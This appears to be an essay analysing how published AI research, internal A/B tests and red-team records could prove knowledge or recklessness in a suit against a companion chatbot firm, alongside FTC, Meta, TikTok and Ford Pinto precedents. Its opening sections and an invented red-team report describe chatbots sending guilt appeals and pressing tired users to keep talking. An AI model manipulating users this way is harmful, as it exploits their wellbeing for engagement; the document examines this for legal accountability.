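Companion apps supply the closest match to the student's complaint. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps, including Chai, responded when a user said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app sent a manipulative message, such as a guilt appeal or a hint that it had something more to tell. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase came from curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, which weakens a company's argument that extra minutes show satisfaction. The added time may still be small, since people who have said goodbye usually mean to leave. The audit also can't establish why the apps responded as they did. A guilt appeal could result from a reward for minutes, a written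 instruction, or imitation of clingy dialogue in the training text.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, covers nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative cues and, separately, whether people's beliefs or behavior changed compared with a control group. The other studies here tend to blur these two questions. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, so their work provides evidence only about the model's use of manipulative cues, and an injured plaintiff also needs evidence of the effect on people. None of the work with real people has tested the selective targeting of a susceptible minority.

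### Foreseeable by whom, and since when

Suppose the companion chatbot firm released its product in January 2024. By then, two public papers had reported that rewarding continued conversation lengthened chats and that a similar reward made one chatbot more provocative. The firm's lawyers would argue that neither paper concerned compulsive use. A release in January 2026 would be harder to defend, because by then researchers had published the work on simulated approval and on companion apps' farewells, and Cheng and colleagues had posted a preprint in October 2025. The firm's remaining argument would be that a few papers, some not yet in a journal, are not generally accepted science.

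Whether anyone at the firm had read these papers makes no difference to claims that depend on what was knowable, but it matters a great deal for punitive damages or fraud. The papers would be the same whether or not the managers had read them or wanted compulsive users, so for a juror their publication has a likelihood ratio of about 1 on the question of purpose.

The papers also can't show how the firm's own chatbot behaved. The firm may have used a different model, mixed the engagement reward with stronger signals, or caught the problem in testing. In cases about toxic chemicals, lawyers ask whether a substance can cause a disease at all, which they call general causation, and then whether it caused this plaintiff's illness. Published experiments help answer the first question. In a chatbot case, the student must also show that the reward produced the behavior in the product she used, before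 showing that the behavior harmed her.

### How an expert would use the studies, and how the defense would answer

Research usually reaches a jury through an expert witness. Under the federal rules, the expert can rely on studies that are not in evidence and can read jurors passages from a reliable publication, but the jurors don't get the publication as an exhibit in the jury room. The judge must first find it more likely than not that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether other researchers have tested and reviewed the method, how often it errs, and whether the field accepts it.

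The defense's obvious target is the experiments' use of simulated users, and it has a good precedent in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). In that case, an electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony, finding "too great an analytical gap" between the data and their opinion. An experiment in which a language model plays a gullible patient and rewards bad advice is open to the same objection.

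The best way to close the gap is to test the firm's own system. If the student's lawyers obtain the reward model in discovery, their expert can give it pairs of replies to a user who says goodnight, one that lets her go and one that pleads with her to stay, and see which scores higher. With enough access, the expert could train two copies of the chatbot, one with the engagement signal and one without, and compare them. The lawyers could then use the published studies to explain why anyone should have thought to run the comparison.

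On cross-examination, the defense would question each study in turn. In the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the difference between the groups mixes the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. De Freitas and colleagues call their 1,200 farewells real, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of those conversations. They also cite earlier work in which companion apps reduced loneliness, which would help the defense. The Chai paper has unfilled placeholders where a few of its figures should be. These don't affect its main results, but they would make an expert who relies on the paper look careless.

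Federal judges often bar experts from testifying about what a company knew or intended, reasoning that jurors can draw that inference themselves. The expert can say that by late 2024 researchers had shown how training on approval could lead a chatbot to target susceptible users. To show what the company knew or intended, the student needs internal evidence, such as a message in which an engineer sent the paper to the manager who set the reward, and the manager's reply.

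## Internal A/B tests as proof of knowledge

A company's A/B tests can often show what it knew about its own product, which published experiments don't show even when they make a harm foreseeable. The tests assign users to versions at random, so large groups start out nearly identical. If the group with the new version then sleeps less, the new version is very likely the reason.

Most company records can't establish that a product caused harm. If an analyst at a companion chatbot firm finds that heavy users sleep badly, the chatbot may be keeping them up, or people who can't sleep may open it because they are awake anyway. An A/B test removes the second explanation by randomly assigning users to different versions of the chatbot, so that both groups start with about the same share of insomniacs.

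A test also has a start date, an end date and usually a decision about whether to release the change. Product teams often write down the reasons for that decision and who approved it. The student's lawyers may therefore learn from a single file what the company knew, when it knew it and what it did next. They also learn that the company had another version that worked.

### A notification test with invented numbers

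Suppose the firm sends a new late-evening notification, "I was thinking about you," to 100,000 users for two weeks, while another 100,000 users don't get it. The firm takes daily minutes of use from its logs and asks people in both groups whether they lost sleep that week because of the chatbot. In each group, 20,000 people answer.

| | Without the notification | With it | Difference | Margin of error |
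|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily minutes | 42.0 | 43.5 | +1.5 | ±0.5 |
| Users reporting lost sleep | 4.0% | 4.6% | +0.6 points | ±0.4 points |

The margin for the minutes is 1.96 × √(s²/n + s²/n), where n is the number of people in each group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely users differ. If s is 60 minutes, the margin is 1.96 × 60 × √(2/100,000), or about 0.5 minutes. For a percentage p, the formula uses p(1 − p) in place of s², which gives 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96/20,000 + 0.046 × 0.954/20,000), or about 0.4 points. Ranges computed this way contain the true effect in about 95% of tests. Here the notification probably adds 1 to 2 minutes a day and causes 2 to 10 more people per thousand to report losing sleep.

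If the firm sends the notification to all ten million of its users, the best estimate is that 60,000 more people will report lost sleep each week. Managers who read the result and shipped the notification unchanged knew about the danger before release, which is strong evidence that they were reckless about users' sleep. The file doesn't prove that they wanted anyone to lose sleep, and it contains nothing about depression because nobody measured it.

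The A/B test is also weak evidence about the student herself. Of every 46 users who reported lost sleep with the notification, about 40 would have reported it anyway, so on these figures there is roughly a 13% chance that the notification caused hers. Some courts look for a doubling of risk before they accept statistics alone as proof of what injured one person. Her lawyers would need her own logs, perhaps showing that she opened the app at midnight within a minute of each notification.

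Suppose the firm moves the notification to the afternoon, tests it again, finds that lost sleep differs by 0.1 points with the same margin of error, and ships that version. The file still proves that managers knew about the danger of the first version, but it also shows that they acted on it. The student's lawyers could point out that the range still reaches 0.5 points, or 50,000 people. That may be enough to prove negligence, but it is hardly enough to prove conscious disregard.

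If the firm never asked about sleep, the file proves only that the firm wanted users to spend more minutes and that they did. An average increase of 1.5 minutes could mean half an hour more for 5% of users and no change for everyone else. The logs would show who was awake at three in the morning, so a careful firm could have checked easily, which supports a negligence claim. To prove knowledge, the student would need evidence that someone at the firm suspected a problem and avoided investigating it.

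The firm's statistician could still honestly tell managers that the gap in lost sleep was not statistically significant. Large companies run many tests at once and track many outcomes in each. At the usual 5% threshold, about one comparison in twenty will look like a real effect even when a change does nothing, so a firm that tracked 40 outcomes should expect two false alarms. A common correction divides the threshold by 40, to 0.125%. A gap this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time, so it does not meet the corrected threshold.

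But the correction reduces false alarms by making real harms easier to miss, which is a poor trade-off when users' health is at stake. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that reports of harm from a cold remedy could be important to investors even if they were not statistically significant. The sensible response to an ambiguous warning is to run the test again. A firm that did so and found no harm has a good defense, while one that cited the correction and shipped knowingly took a risk.

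The number of tests matters more when a plaintiff has to prove who knew. An executive at a company that runs thousands of tests may never have seen this one, and the tobacco appeal requires evidence about the people who made the decision or the statement. The firm may also object that two weeks is too short because users could learn to ignore the notification, but they could also become more tired every week. A firm can find out which happens by withholding the feature from a random group for several months. If it didn't, and used two weeks of data on minutes of use to justify the launch, it can't easily dismiss two weeks of data on sleep.

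### Credit Karma's "pre-approved" offers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used A/B tests as evidence that companies knew they were misleading customers. Credit Karma offers credit-monitoring tools and markets other companies' credit cards to its members. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2022), Credit Karma told members between 2018 and 2021 that they were "pre-approved" for cards when the card companies had not approved them. For many of the offers, the card companies rejected almost a third of applicants, and applying could lower a person's credit score.

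Credit Karma tested its wording and found that "pre-approved" drew more clicks than telling people they had "excellent" odds, though the public version of the FTC's complaint omits how many more. The FTC also quoted a company document that attributed the difference to the "certainty" the claim gave people. In a note for businesses, the FTC (2022) argued that Credit Karma "knew what it was doing" when it chose this wording over the alternatives.

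Extra clicks don't prove that a company lied, since true promises attract customers too. The evidence that Credit Karma knew its "pre-approved" promise was false came from other records. Its training materials warned customer service staff to expect people asking how a card company could have declined them for a pre-approved card. One support employee conceded to a frustrated customer that the company should say so if a person only had a good chance of approval. The A/B test was relevant to a defense Credit Karma could have raised, that nobody took "pre-approved" literally because some of the emails said further down that approval wasn't guaranteed. That argument is hard to make if the company believed the wording worked because it sounded certain.

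Credit Karma told CBS News that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and did not use "dark patterns", the agency's term for designs that trick users. It paid $3 million and neither admitted nor denied the claims, so no court evaluated the A/B test as evidence.

### Amazon's clearer sign-up pages

The FTC had a longer series of experiments to draw on when it sued Amazon over Prime, a paid membership for fast shipping and video. Amazon offers a free trial during checkout, then charges people until they cancel. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that millions of people had joined without realizing it. A prominent button reading "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" started the trial, while the option to decline was a much less noticeable link.

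In 2018 an Amazon team tested clearer pages on a small share of US customers. It relabeled the button "Start your 30-day FREE trial", changed the link to "No Thanks" and moved the price and automatic renewal terms out of the fine print. Subscriptions fell by an amount not given in the public complaint, and the Prime division dropped the changes. The FTC says executives met that September to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones.

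In 2019 an Amazon senior vice president, Russell Grandinetti, allegedly told staff to improve the Prime sign-up pages, but only "while not hurting signups". Amazon adopted clearer pages anyway in September 2020. Subscriptions fell, Prime was on course to miss its financial goals, and two other executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, decided to restore the old design. A memo they approved in 2021 cited "results from our experiments" and the "shock to business performance" as reasons not to make the sign-up page clearer.

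A fall in sign-ups after Amazon made a page clearer does not prove that it had tricked the people it lost, because a more visible price also deters some customers who would otherwise have joined knowingly. To separate the two groups, the FTC relied on other records. In Amazon's surveys, some people who canceled said they had never meant to join, and in 2020 the company estimated how many subscribers were unaware of their membership. An internal memo that year described clearer designs as projects that "right size" the membership to "intentional and genuine members". Its writers therefore expected to lose subscribers who had not chosen to join.

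Amazon's staff recognized that short-term measures can mislead. A 2020 memo called the company's approach "short sighted" because experiments had focused on sign-ups and paid members rather than trust. A test that counts sign-ups records an accidental one as a success, and the customer may not notice until charges begin after the 30-day trial. The short-term measure therefore made the design the FTC was challenging look better than it was.

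Amazon's cancellation process, Iliad, took four pages and six clicks. The FTC alleged that Amazon judged the process by the number of cancellations it prevented. That measure is better evidence of purpose than a count of sign-ups, because it includes only people who had already started to cancel. The measure resembles a chatbot reward that applies only after the user has said goodbye.

Amazon argued that internal discussions of clarity were irrelevant to whether the pages were clear, and that the unaware subscribers were a low percentage of all Prime members. The FTC replied that the estimate of unaware subscribers left people out and that the right comparison was with people who had joined through the disputed pages. Judge John Chun did not have to settle either point in his *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024),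 because the pages themselves were unclear enough for the case to proceed.

Knowledge mattered more for civil penalties. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) reported that the judge thought the alleged facts could establish "actual or constructive knowledge" that the pages misled people. In its *Motion to Certify Interlocutory Appeal* (2025), Amazon argued that the agency had to prove Amazon knew its conduct was unlawful, an argument the judge had already rejected. If Amazon were right, an A/B test could hardly ever justify a penalty, because it measures what customers do, not what the law allows.

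In September 2025, shortly before trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by taking people's billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. That ruling did not require evidence from A/B tests. But the *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) describes the defendants' understanding of customers' problems as "disputed". The FTC cited the cancellation surveys and a document that called unintentional enrollment "an unspoken cancer". Several employees had testified that only a small number of people joined by accident, and the executives said they worked constantly to improve the customer experience and did not think the pages were deceptive.

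The parties settled before a jury could decide the case, on the fourth day of a trial that began on September 22 (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion to customers, whom the FTC estimated at 35 million. The defendants neither admitted nor denied the allegations (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction*, 2025). Amazon said that it and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, 2025).

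### Meta's deactivation study

Engagement cases need evidence about health effects, which companies test less often than sign-ups. US school districts suing Meta and other platforms have cited Project Mercury, a study Meta began in 2019. Morris reported in *Allegations against Meta* that the study's aims included learning how Meta's apps affected polarization, news habits and well-being.

In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In court filings, school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about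 the company. A staff member disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another compared keeping quiet to the tobacco industry's conduct, The American Bazaar reported. Meta says it ended the project because the methods were flawed and the results inconclusive.

Meta's complaint about the media narrative is legitimate. Users in an ordinary A/B test don't know which version they have, but people who give up Facebook know they have given it up. Those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. The four-week experiment by Allcott and colleagues had the same weakness, and found an average improvement in well-being of only about 0.09 standard deviations.

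Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people beforehand what they expect, or by changing the feed for a random group without telling them or asking anyone to quit. Few organizations were better placed than Meta to run such a study. Meta did not continue, which fits the plaintiffs' account but also fits a company giving up on a bad design. The dates of the messages would help a jury decide between these explanations, because a criticism of the method is more believable if reviewers raised it before seeing the results.

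Even on the plaintiffs' account, the study proves less than the hypothetical notification test would. It measured the effect of leaving Facebook entirely for one week, so it can't identify a harmful feature, and no launch decision followed from it. It is evidence that some people at Meta knew of a possible danger by 2020. Information for Practice's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* reports that the filing also alleges Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. An average across all Facebook users would not have quantified harm to girls either, although the finding makes Meta's answer look incomplete.

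### TikTok's screen-time limit

TikTok tested a safety feature that hardly worked. In March 2023 the company announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. Teenagers who reached the limit could enter a passcode and keep watching, which the company's head of trust and safety called an "active decision" (Fortune, 2023).

Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok the following year and quoted its internal test results. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%. If every teenager had stopped at the 60-minute limit, the average would have been at most 60 minutes. The state says TikTok did not revisit the issue and judged the tool partly by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Michigan Public (2024) reports that a project manager wrote,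 "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

The state alleges that TikTok also planned to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. An executive allegedly approved the feature only if its effect on the company's "core metrics" was minimal, SHOOTonline reported.

The 10% rule is better evidence of intent than the measured effect, because a company can honestly try to reduce use and fail, while a rule about what to do with a result records what the company wanted. Companies set such limits for ordinary launches, since a sudden drop in use may mean that something has broken. But for a tool that is supposed to reduce use, a large drop would normally count as success. If the allegation is true, the rule is good evidence that TikTok wanted to hold teenagers' attention. The small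 effect could support a deception claim if TikTok had told parents that the limit worked, but it is poor evidence that the limit itself hurt anyone, since a weak safety feature is no worse than none.

TikTok said that Kentucky had picked misleading quotes and taken outdated documents out of context. Plaintiffs do select their evidence, and selection can make almost any large company look bad. If lawyers search ten thousand tests and find one damaging decision, the likelihood ratio for that find is not much more than 1, because such a long search would probably find one at a well-meaning company too. A repeated pattern is stronger evidence, so Amazon's alleged reversals in 2018 and 2020 count for more together than either would alone. A defendant can also respond with its own files. TikTok could show jurors any launches it approved even though they reduced use, and federal evidence rules let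 a party insist that the rest of a misleadingly quoted document be admitted too.

### Whether the law punishes testing

Suppose a rival of the companion chatbot firm releases the same late-evening notification but measures only minutes of use. Its users lose just as much sleep, but only the first firm has a record of it. Companies argue that verdicts based on such records will lead companies to stop testing for harm.

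They are partly right. If the student asks for punitive damages, the rival can truthfully say that it knew nothing, but she can still sue the rival for defective or negligent design. The firm that ran the test is worse off only if it shipped the notification unchanged. If it shipped the afternoon version, the test would be its best evidence.

Ambiguous results are a more serious problem. A firm that tests for many kinds of harm will get alarming results, some of them by chance, and a plaintiff's lawyer can show any of them to a jury. The firm can protect itself by recording at the time why it discounted a result and how it checked. Stopping the research is also risky, because the school districts suing Meta cite its decision to end Project Mercury as evidence against the company.

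The FTC's settlements do little to change the incentive to stay ignorant. The final order against Credit Karma, published in January 2023, requires the company to keep records of any A/B tests, surveys and similar research on its approval claims, but doesn't require it to do any research. Amazon must keep a copy of every enrollment and cancellation screen, but the list of records in its order doesn't mention experiments. Drug makers can't gain by staying ignorant in this way, because since 1938 US law has required them to test new drugs for safety before selling them.

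## Red-team and safety-test records

A red team deliberately looks for harms that an A/B test may reveal by accident. The red team's report is often the most direct evidence of which dangers a company knew about before release. It is also evidence that the company tried to find them, so both sides in a lawsuit can use it.

### What the record contains

Suppose that three weeks before release, testers at the companion chatbot firm pose as tired users who want to stop talking. They file this report, whose entries are invented for this example.

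| Field | Entry | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard tested | Chatbot presses a tired user to stay | The firm had thought of the danger |
| Failure rate | 60 of 400 attempts (15%) | The firm knew its chatbot did this |
| Severity | High for users who are already losing sleep | The firm knew the failure was serious |
| Recommendation | Have the chatbot accept a goodbye; two weeks' work, about 1% fewer minutes | A safer design existed, at a known cost |
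| Remaining risk | Vice president for product accepts it; release on schedule, review in the autumn | Who knew, and who chose to go ahead |

The hazard and failure rate bear on knowledge, while the severity grade, recommendation and acceptance of the remaining risk bear on recklessness. The name on the last line matters most for punitive damages, which depend on what senior people did or approved. If that line is blank, the student has to find another way to prove who decided.

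The choice of hazards to test for matters too. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public testing events, asks who gets to define problematic behavior. If the firm's testers looked only for weapons advice and hate speech, a clean report is no evidence that the chatbot avoids keeping users up at night.

Jurors could easily mistake the 15% for the rate among ordinary users, which may differ because testers write prompts to provoke failures. Suppose the firm's logs show that 50,000 users say goodnight after 2 a.m. on a typical night. If the chatbot pressed 15% of them to stay, it would do so 7,500 times a night. To rely on that estimate, the student's expert would have to show that the test prompts resembled what those users type.

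Even if the testers had seen no failures in 400 attempts, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 400, or 0.75%, which would affect 375 people a night.

### The Pinto's crash tests

The closest precedent involves a Ford Pinto. In May 1972 the six-month-old car stalled on a California freeway, and a car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles an hour hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

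The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) describes crash tests Ford ran while developing the Pinto. Ford was testing whether the design would meet a proposed federal limit on fuel leaks in 20-mile-an-hour crashes. The prototypes failed at 21 miles an hour, when the impact drove the fuel tank forward and punctured it. In a production Pinto, the crash tore the filler neck from the tank, and a bolt head punctured it. Cars with a rubber bladder inside the tank passed at the same speed, and cars with the tank above the rear axle passed at 31 miles an hour.

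The judges listed possible fixes costing between $1.80 and $9.95 a car. For $15.30, Ford could have fitted a stiffer rear structure, a smooth axle housing, a better bumper and more crush space, which would have made the tank safe in a collision of this kind at 34 to 38 miles an hour.

Evidence also showed that the test results went up the chain of command to the vice presidents who approved the car. Harley Copp, a former executive in charge of the crash tests, testified that top management went ahead knowing about the danger and the cheap fixes. In April 1971, six months before Ford built Gray's Pinto, attendees at a product review meeting discussed a report that recommended waiting until 1976 to add a bladder or a protective jacket to the tanks of several models, a delay that would save $10.9 million.

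The court held that conscious disregard of other people's safety was enough for punitive damages, rejecting Ford's argument that they required an intention to injure. The judges reasoned that without punitive damages a manufacturer might find it cheaper to compensate victims than to fix the product.

Ford had a better argument about the jury instructions, which referred to conscious disregard of "possible results". Nearly every design has a possible danger and a safer alternative, so under that wording almost any design decision could look malicious. The judges agreed that the test should be probability, but they upheld the verdict because the plaintiffs had argued that injury was a virtual certainty. This distinction matters for red teams because their findings often begin as possibilities. One alarming reply in a thousand attempts proves that a failure can happen, but to prove conscious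 disregard, the student would want evidence that someone at the firm had worked out how often it would happen.

The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, about 44 times his compensation. The trial judge found this excessive and gave him a choice between $3.5 million and a new trial. He accepted the lower figure but appealed, and the appeals court upheld the reduction. Ford also asked for a "clear and convincing" standard of proof but was refused. California adopted that standard in 1987, along with the requirement that the conduct be "despicable", so a plaintiff with the same evidence would find it harder to win punitive damages today.

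Popular accounts of the case are less reliable than the opinion. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had delayed the improvements because of a cost-benefit analysis that put a price on human life. But the famous memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers across American cars generally, according to research by the law professor Gary Schwartz. WardsAuto later cited that research in correcting its own account. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) repeats Schwartz's finding that the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars, against 7.3 for small cars overall. A different Ford analysis, limited to rear-end fires, put the Pinto's death rate about a fifth above that of comparable cars.

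A chatbot company can make a similar defense by pointing to its product's overall safety and to any users it has made less lonely. This defense helps when jurors weigh a design's benefits against its dangers, but it is weaker against evidence that managers knew of one serious failure and rejected a cheap fix.

### Why a finding is seldom evidence of purpose

A red-team finding is weak evidence that a developer intended the harm it describes, because a firm could receive the same report whether it wanted compulsive users or dreaded them. Ford's crash tests on the Pinto would likewise have been poor evidence that it wanted its customers to burn, though nobody had to prove that. The decision to test should slightly lower a juror's estimate that a firm's purpose was compulsive use, since a firm with that purpose has less reason to pay testers to look for the problem.

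Evidence of purpose would have to come from how the firm responded to the report. If a product manager read that the chatbot pleads with tired users and asked the engineers to make it plead more often, the report would help show what he meant. If instead the firm delayed the release to train the chatbot to accept a goodbye, retested it and cut the failures from 60 to 4, the report would be one of the defense's best exhibits.

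The record is most damaging when it shows a severe failure, a fix with few drawbacks and a release without that fix. A severity grade is one tester's judgment, though, and managers may have had good reasons to doubt it. A fix can also do more harm than the fault. If the firm's only remedy was to make the chatbot refuse all conversation after midnight, it would cut off people who talk to it because they can't sleep. The recommendation in the invented report would not do that, and its main drawback is a 1% drop in the minutes users spend with the chatbot. If the vice president turned it down to avoid that drop, his decision would be evidence of recklessness toward users' sleep and of a purpose to hold their attention.

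(Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that it shortened safety testing of GPT-4o before release.)

### Fixes made after the injury

Developers change chatbots every few weeks, so many records in these cases concern fixes made after the plaintiff was hurt. Rule 407 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* bars using such fixes to prove fault. The committee notes in the U.S. Code's *Rule 407* (2010) give two reasons for the bar, which are that it avoids discouraging repairs and that a repair is not an admission of fault. They quote an English judge who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older" it must have been foolish before.

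The feasibility exception is of little use to plaintiffs, because a company can block it by conceding that the fix was possible. But plaintiffs can also use a fix to contradict a witness, such as a manager who testifies that nobody could have made the chatbot safer.

The rule covers only remedial measures, and in *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986) a federal appeals court refused to extend it to tests and reports made after an accident. Suppose the student was hurt in April, and the firm tested its chatbot again and fixed it in May. She couldn't use the fix to prove fault, but she could potentially show the jury the May red-team report. The report could help show that the flaw existed and that earlier testing would have found it, but not that anyone knew about it in April.

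California's version of the rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state supreme court held that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims, so a student suing in state court could offer the May fix as evidence of a design defect.

### The "self-critical analysis" privilege

Companies have also asked judges to keep candid safety reviews out of discovery. The idea dates from a 1970 malpractice case, *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital*, in which a federal judge protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings, reasoning that doctors would stop criticizing one another if patients' lawyers could read them. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* encourages manufacturers to try the argument and cites a ruling that protected consultants' safety reports for American Airlines. The firm concedes that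 most federal appeals courts have declined to adopt the privilege wholesale.

The Ninth Circuit's *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc* (1992) is the hardest ruling for a developer to get around. Kevin Dowling, a ship's officer, slipped on deck and injured his back. He blamed oil leaking from a mooring device and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The trial judge withheld most of them, and Dowling lost. The appeals court ordered a new trial, holding that no such privilege protects routine safety reviews that a company carries out voluntarily before an accident. That describes most red-teaming. (Nor does routine testing become privileged merely because a lawyer is involved, as IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* explains.)

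The court was more sympathetic to investigations after an accident, where people have more reason to hold back. It also thought it might be unfair to make a company hand over damaging assessments that the government had required. Developers may revive that argument as governments begin to require safety tests.

### The duty to warn

A finding also identifies a danger the company could warn about. The finding is most useful in a negligence claim, because the California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) lets a company argue in a strict liability case that the danger was not yet scientifically knowable.

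A warning has to address the specific danger that testing found. Users who read under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes do not learn that it may press them to stay awake. Even a good warning does not excuse a bad design that the firm could easily have changed. But a developer can warn every user overnight, while Ford had to trace car owners by mail. That difficulty helped Ford in 1980, when an Indiana jury acquitted it of reckless homicide over three deaths in a Pinto. The trial was largely about whether Ford had moved quickly enough to warn owners and recall their cars.

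### Does liability discourage testing?

The companies' complaint that the law punishes A/B testing applies to red teams too, and some evidence suggests that jurors punish companies for analyzing risks. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident. They were more likely to award punitive damages when the company had weighed the risk against the cost of a safety improvement and decided not to make the improvement. Viscusi found that even a sound analysis did not protect the company.

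The participants judged a written scenario, not a trial. Multinational Monitor (1999) reported that Viscusi had taken money from Exxon for research on punitive damages and would not say how much. Exxon was then fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The funding doesn't show that the result is wrong. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, replying to Viscusi in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the result unsurprising after the outcry over the Pinto. To explain why, he repeated the story that Ford had rejected an $11 fix after a cost-benefit analysis.

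The experiment shows that writing down a trade-off carries a risk, but not that companies test less as a result. The judges in *Dowling* doubted that they would, noting that carmakers had kept testing after *Grimshaw* because safe products sell better and testing prevents lawsuits. This argument is weaker for chatbots, since buyers can compare cars' crash ratings but have no rating for how hard a chatbot makes it to leave. The risk is more likely to change how testers word their reports. A tester who expects a jury to read her report may write "opportunity for improvement" instead of "dangerous", and her managers may then underestimate the problem.

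A decision not to test can lead to punitive damages. In the California Court of Appeal's *West v. Johnson & Johnson Products, Inc.* (1985), a woman who had developed toxic shock syndrome sued a tampon maker, which argued that nobody could have known of the link before she fell ill in 1980. But customers had complained of infections since 1975, and the company had decided not to investigate further. Federal scientists found the statistical link within about four weeks. The court held that jurors could treat the company's decision as conscious disregard. The trial judge had cut the punitive award from $10 million to $1 million. A chatbot firm that receives hundreds of complaints about lost sleep and never assigns a tester to the problem would be in a similar position.

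Some laws now require testing. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models conduct and document adversarial tests. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, and the Illinois legislature sent a similar bill to the governor in June 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill would require large developers to publish how they review models before release and, from 2028, undergo yearly outside audits. But the state laws concern catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They would not make the companion chatbot firm test for lost sleep, so the chilling effect could still apply to testing for the harms that users are suing over.

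### Proposals to protect testing

Legislators have mostly proposed to protect developers who test and disclose, rather than to keep the test records secret. The RISE Act, which U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers conditional immunity for errors made by AI products that professionals use. In return, developers would have to publicly describe each product, including its limitations and how they evaluated it. Congress has not passed the bill.

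In Illinois, SB 3444 would protect developers from liability for critical harms if they had published safety protocols and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). The bill went to a committee in February 2026, and experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. It would make red-team records more important, because a plaintiff would have to prove recklessness to overcome that protection. A rival bill, SB 3261, would hold developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

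California's SB 813 would have offered companies some legal protection for submitting models to independent testing panels. It stalled in 2025, and the nonprofit Fathom, which backed it, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that it would try again in 2026 with changes to the protection. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from July 2026, would instead set up a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents in confidence and require developers of the riskiest models to give the National Security Agency access 21 days before release.

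Other proposals would protect outside testers, who risk lawsuits or prosecution for probing a company's system without permission. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to protect independent safety researchers, and HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security testers, has written a voluntary pledge that AI companies can adopt, CyberScoop reported. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found no such protection for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten bills it covered. Outside testers matter to plaintiffs because they can publish a failure or report it to the company. A dated email from a tester to the company's safety team is evidence that the company knew of the failure, and the company had no control over its wording.

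## How litigants get the records, and what keeps them out

After filing the complaint, the student's lawyers have to overcome a series of objections before they can read these records and show jurors a launch memo. Losing on any one objection can keep the memo private.

### From the complaint to the courtroom

A company usually begins with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would lose even if every fact in her complaint were true. In federal court she has to allege facts that make her claim plausible. She can describe the managers' state of mind in general terms, but in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) the US Supreme Court held that merely asserting it is not enough. Judges often pause discovery until they rule on the motion, so she has to write the complaint from her own chats, published research, the firm's public statements and whatever former employees have disclosed. State attorneys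 general have an advantage because consumer-protection laws generally let them demand documents before they sue.

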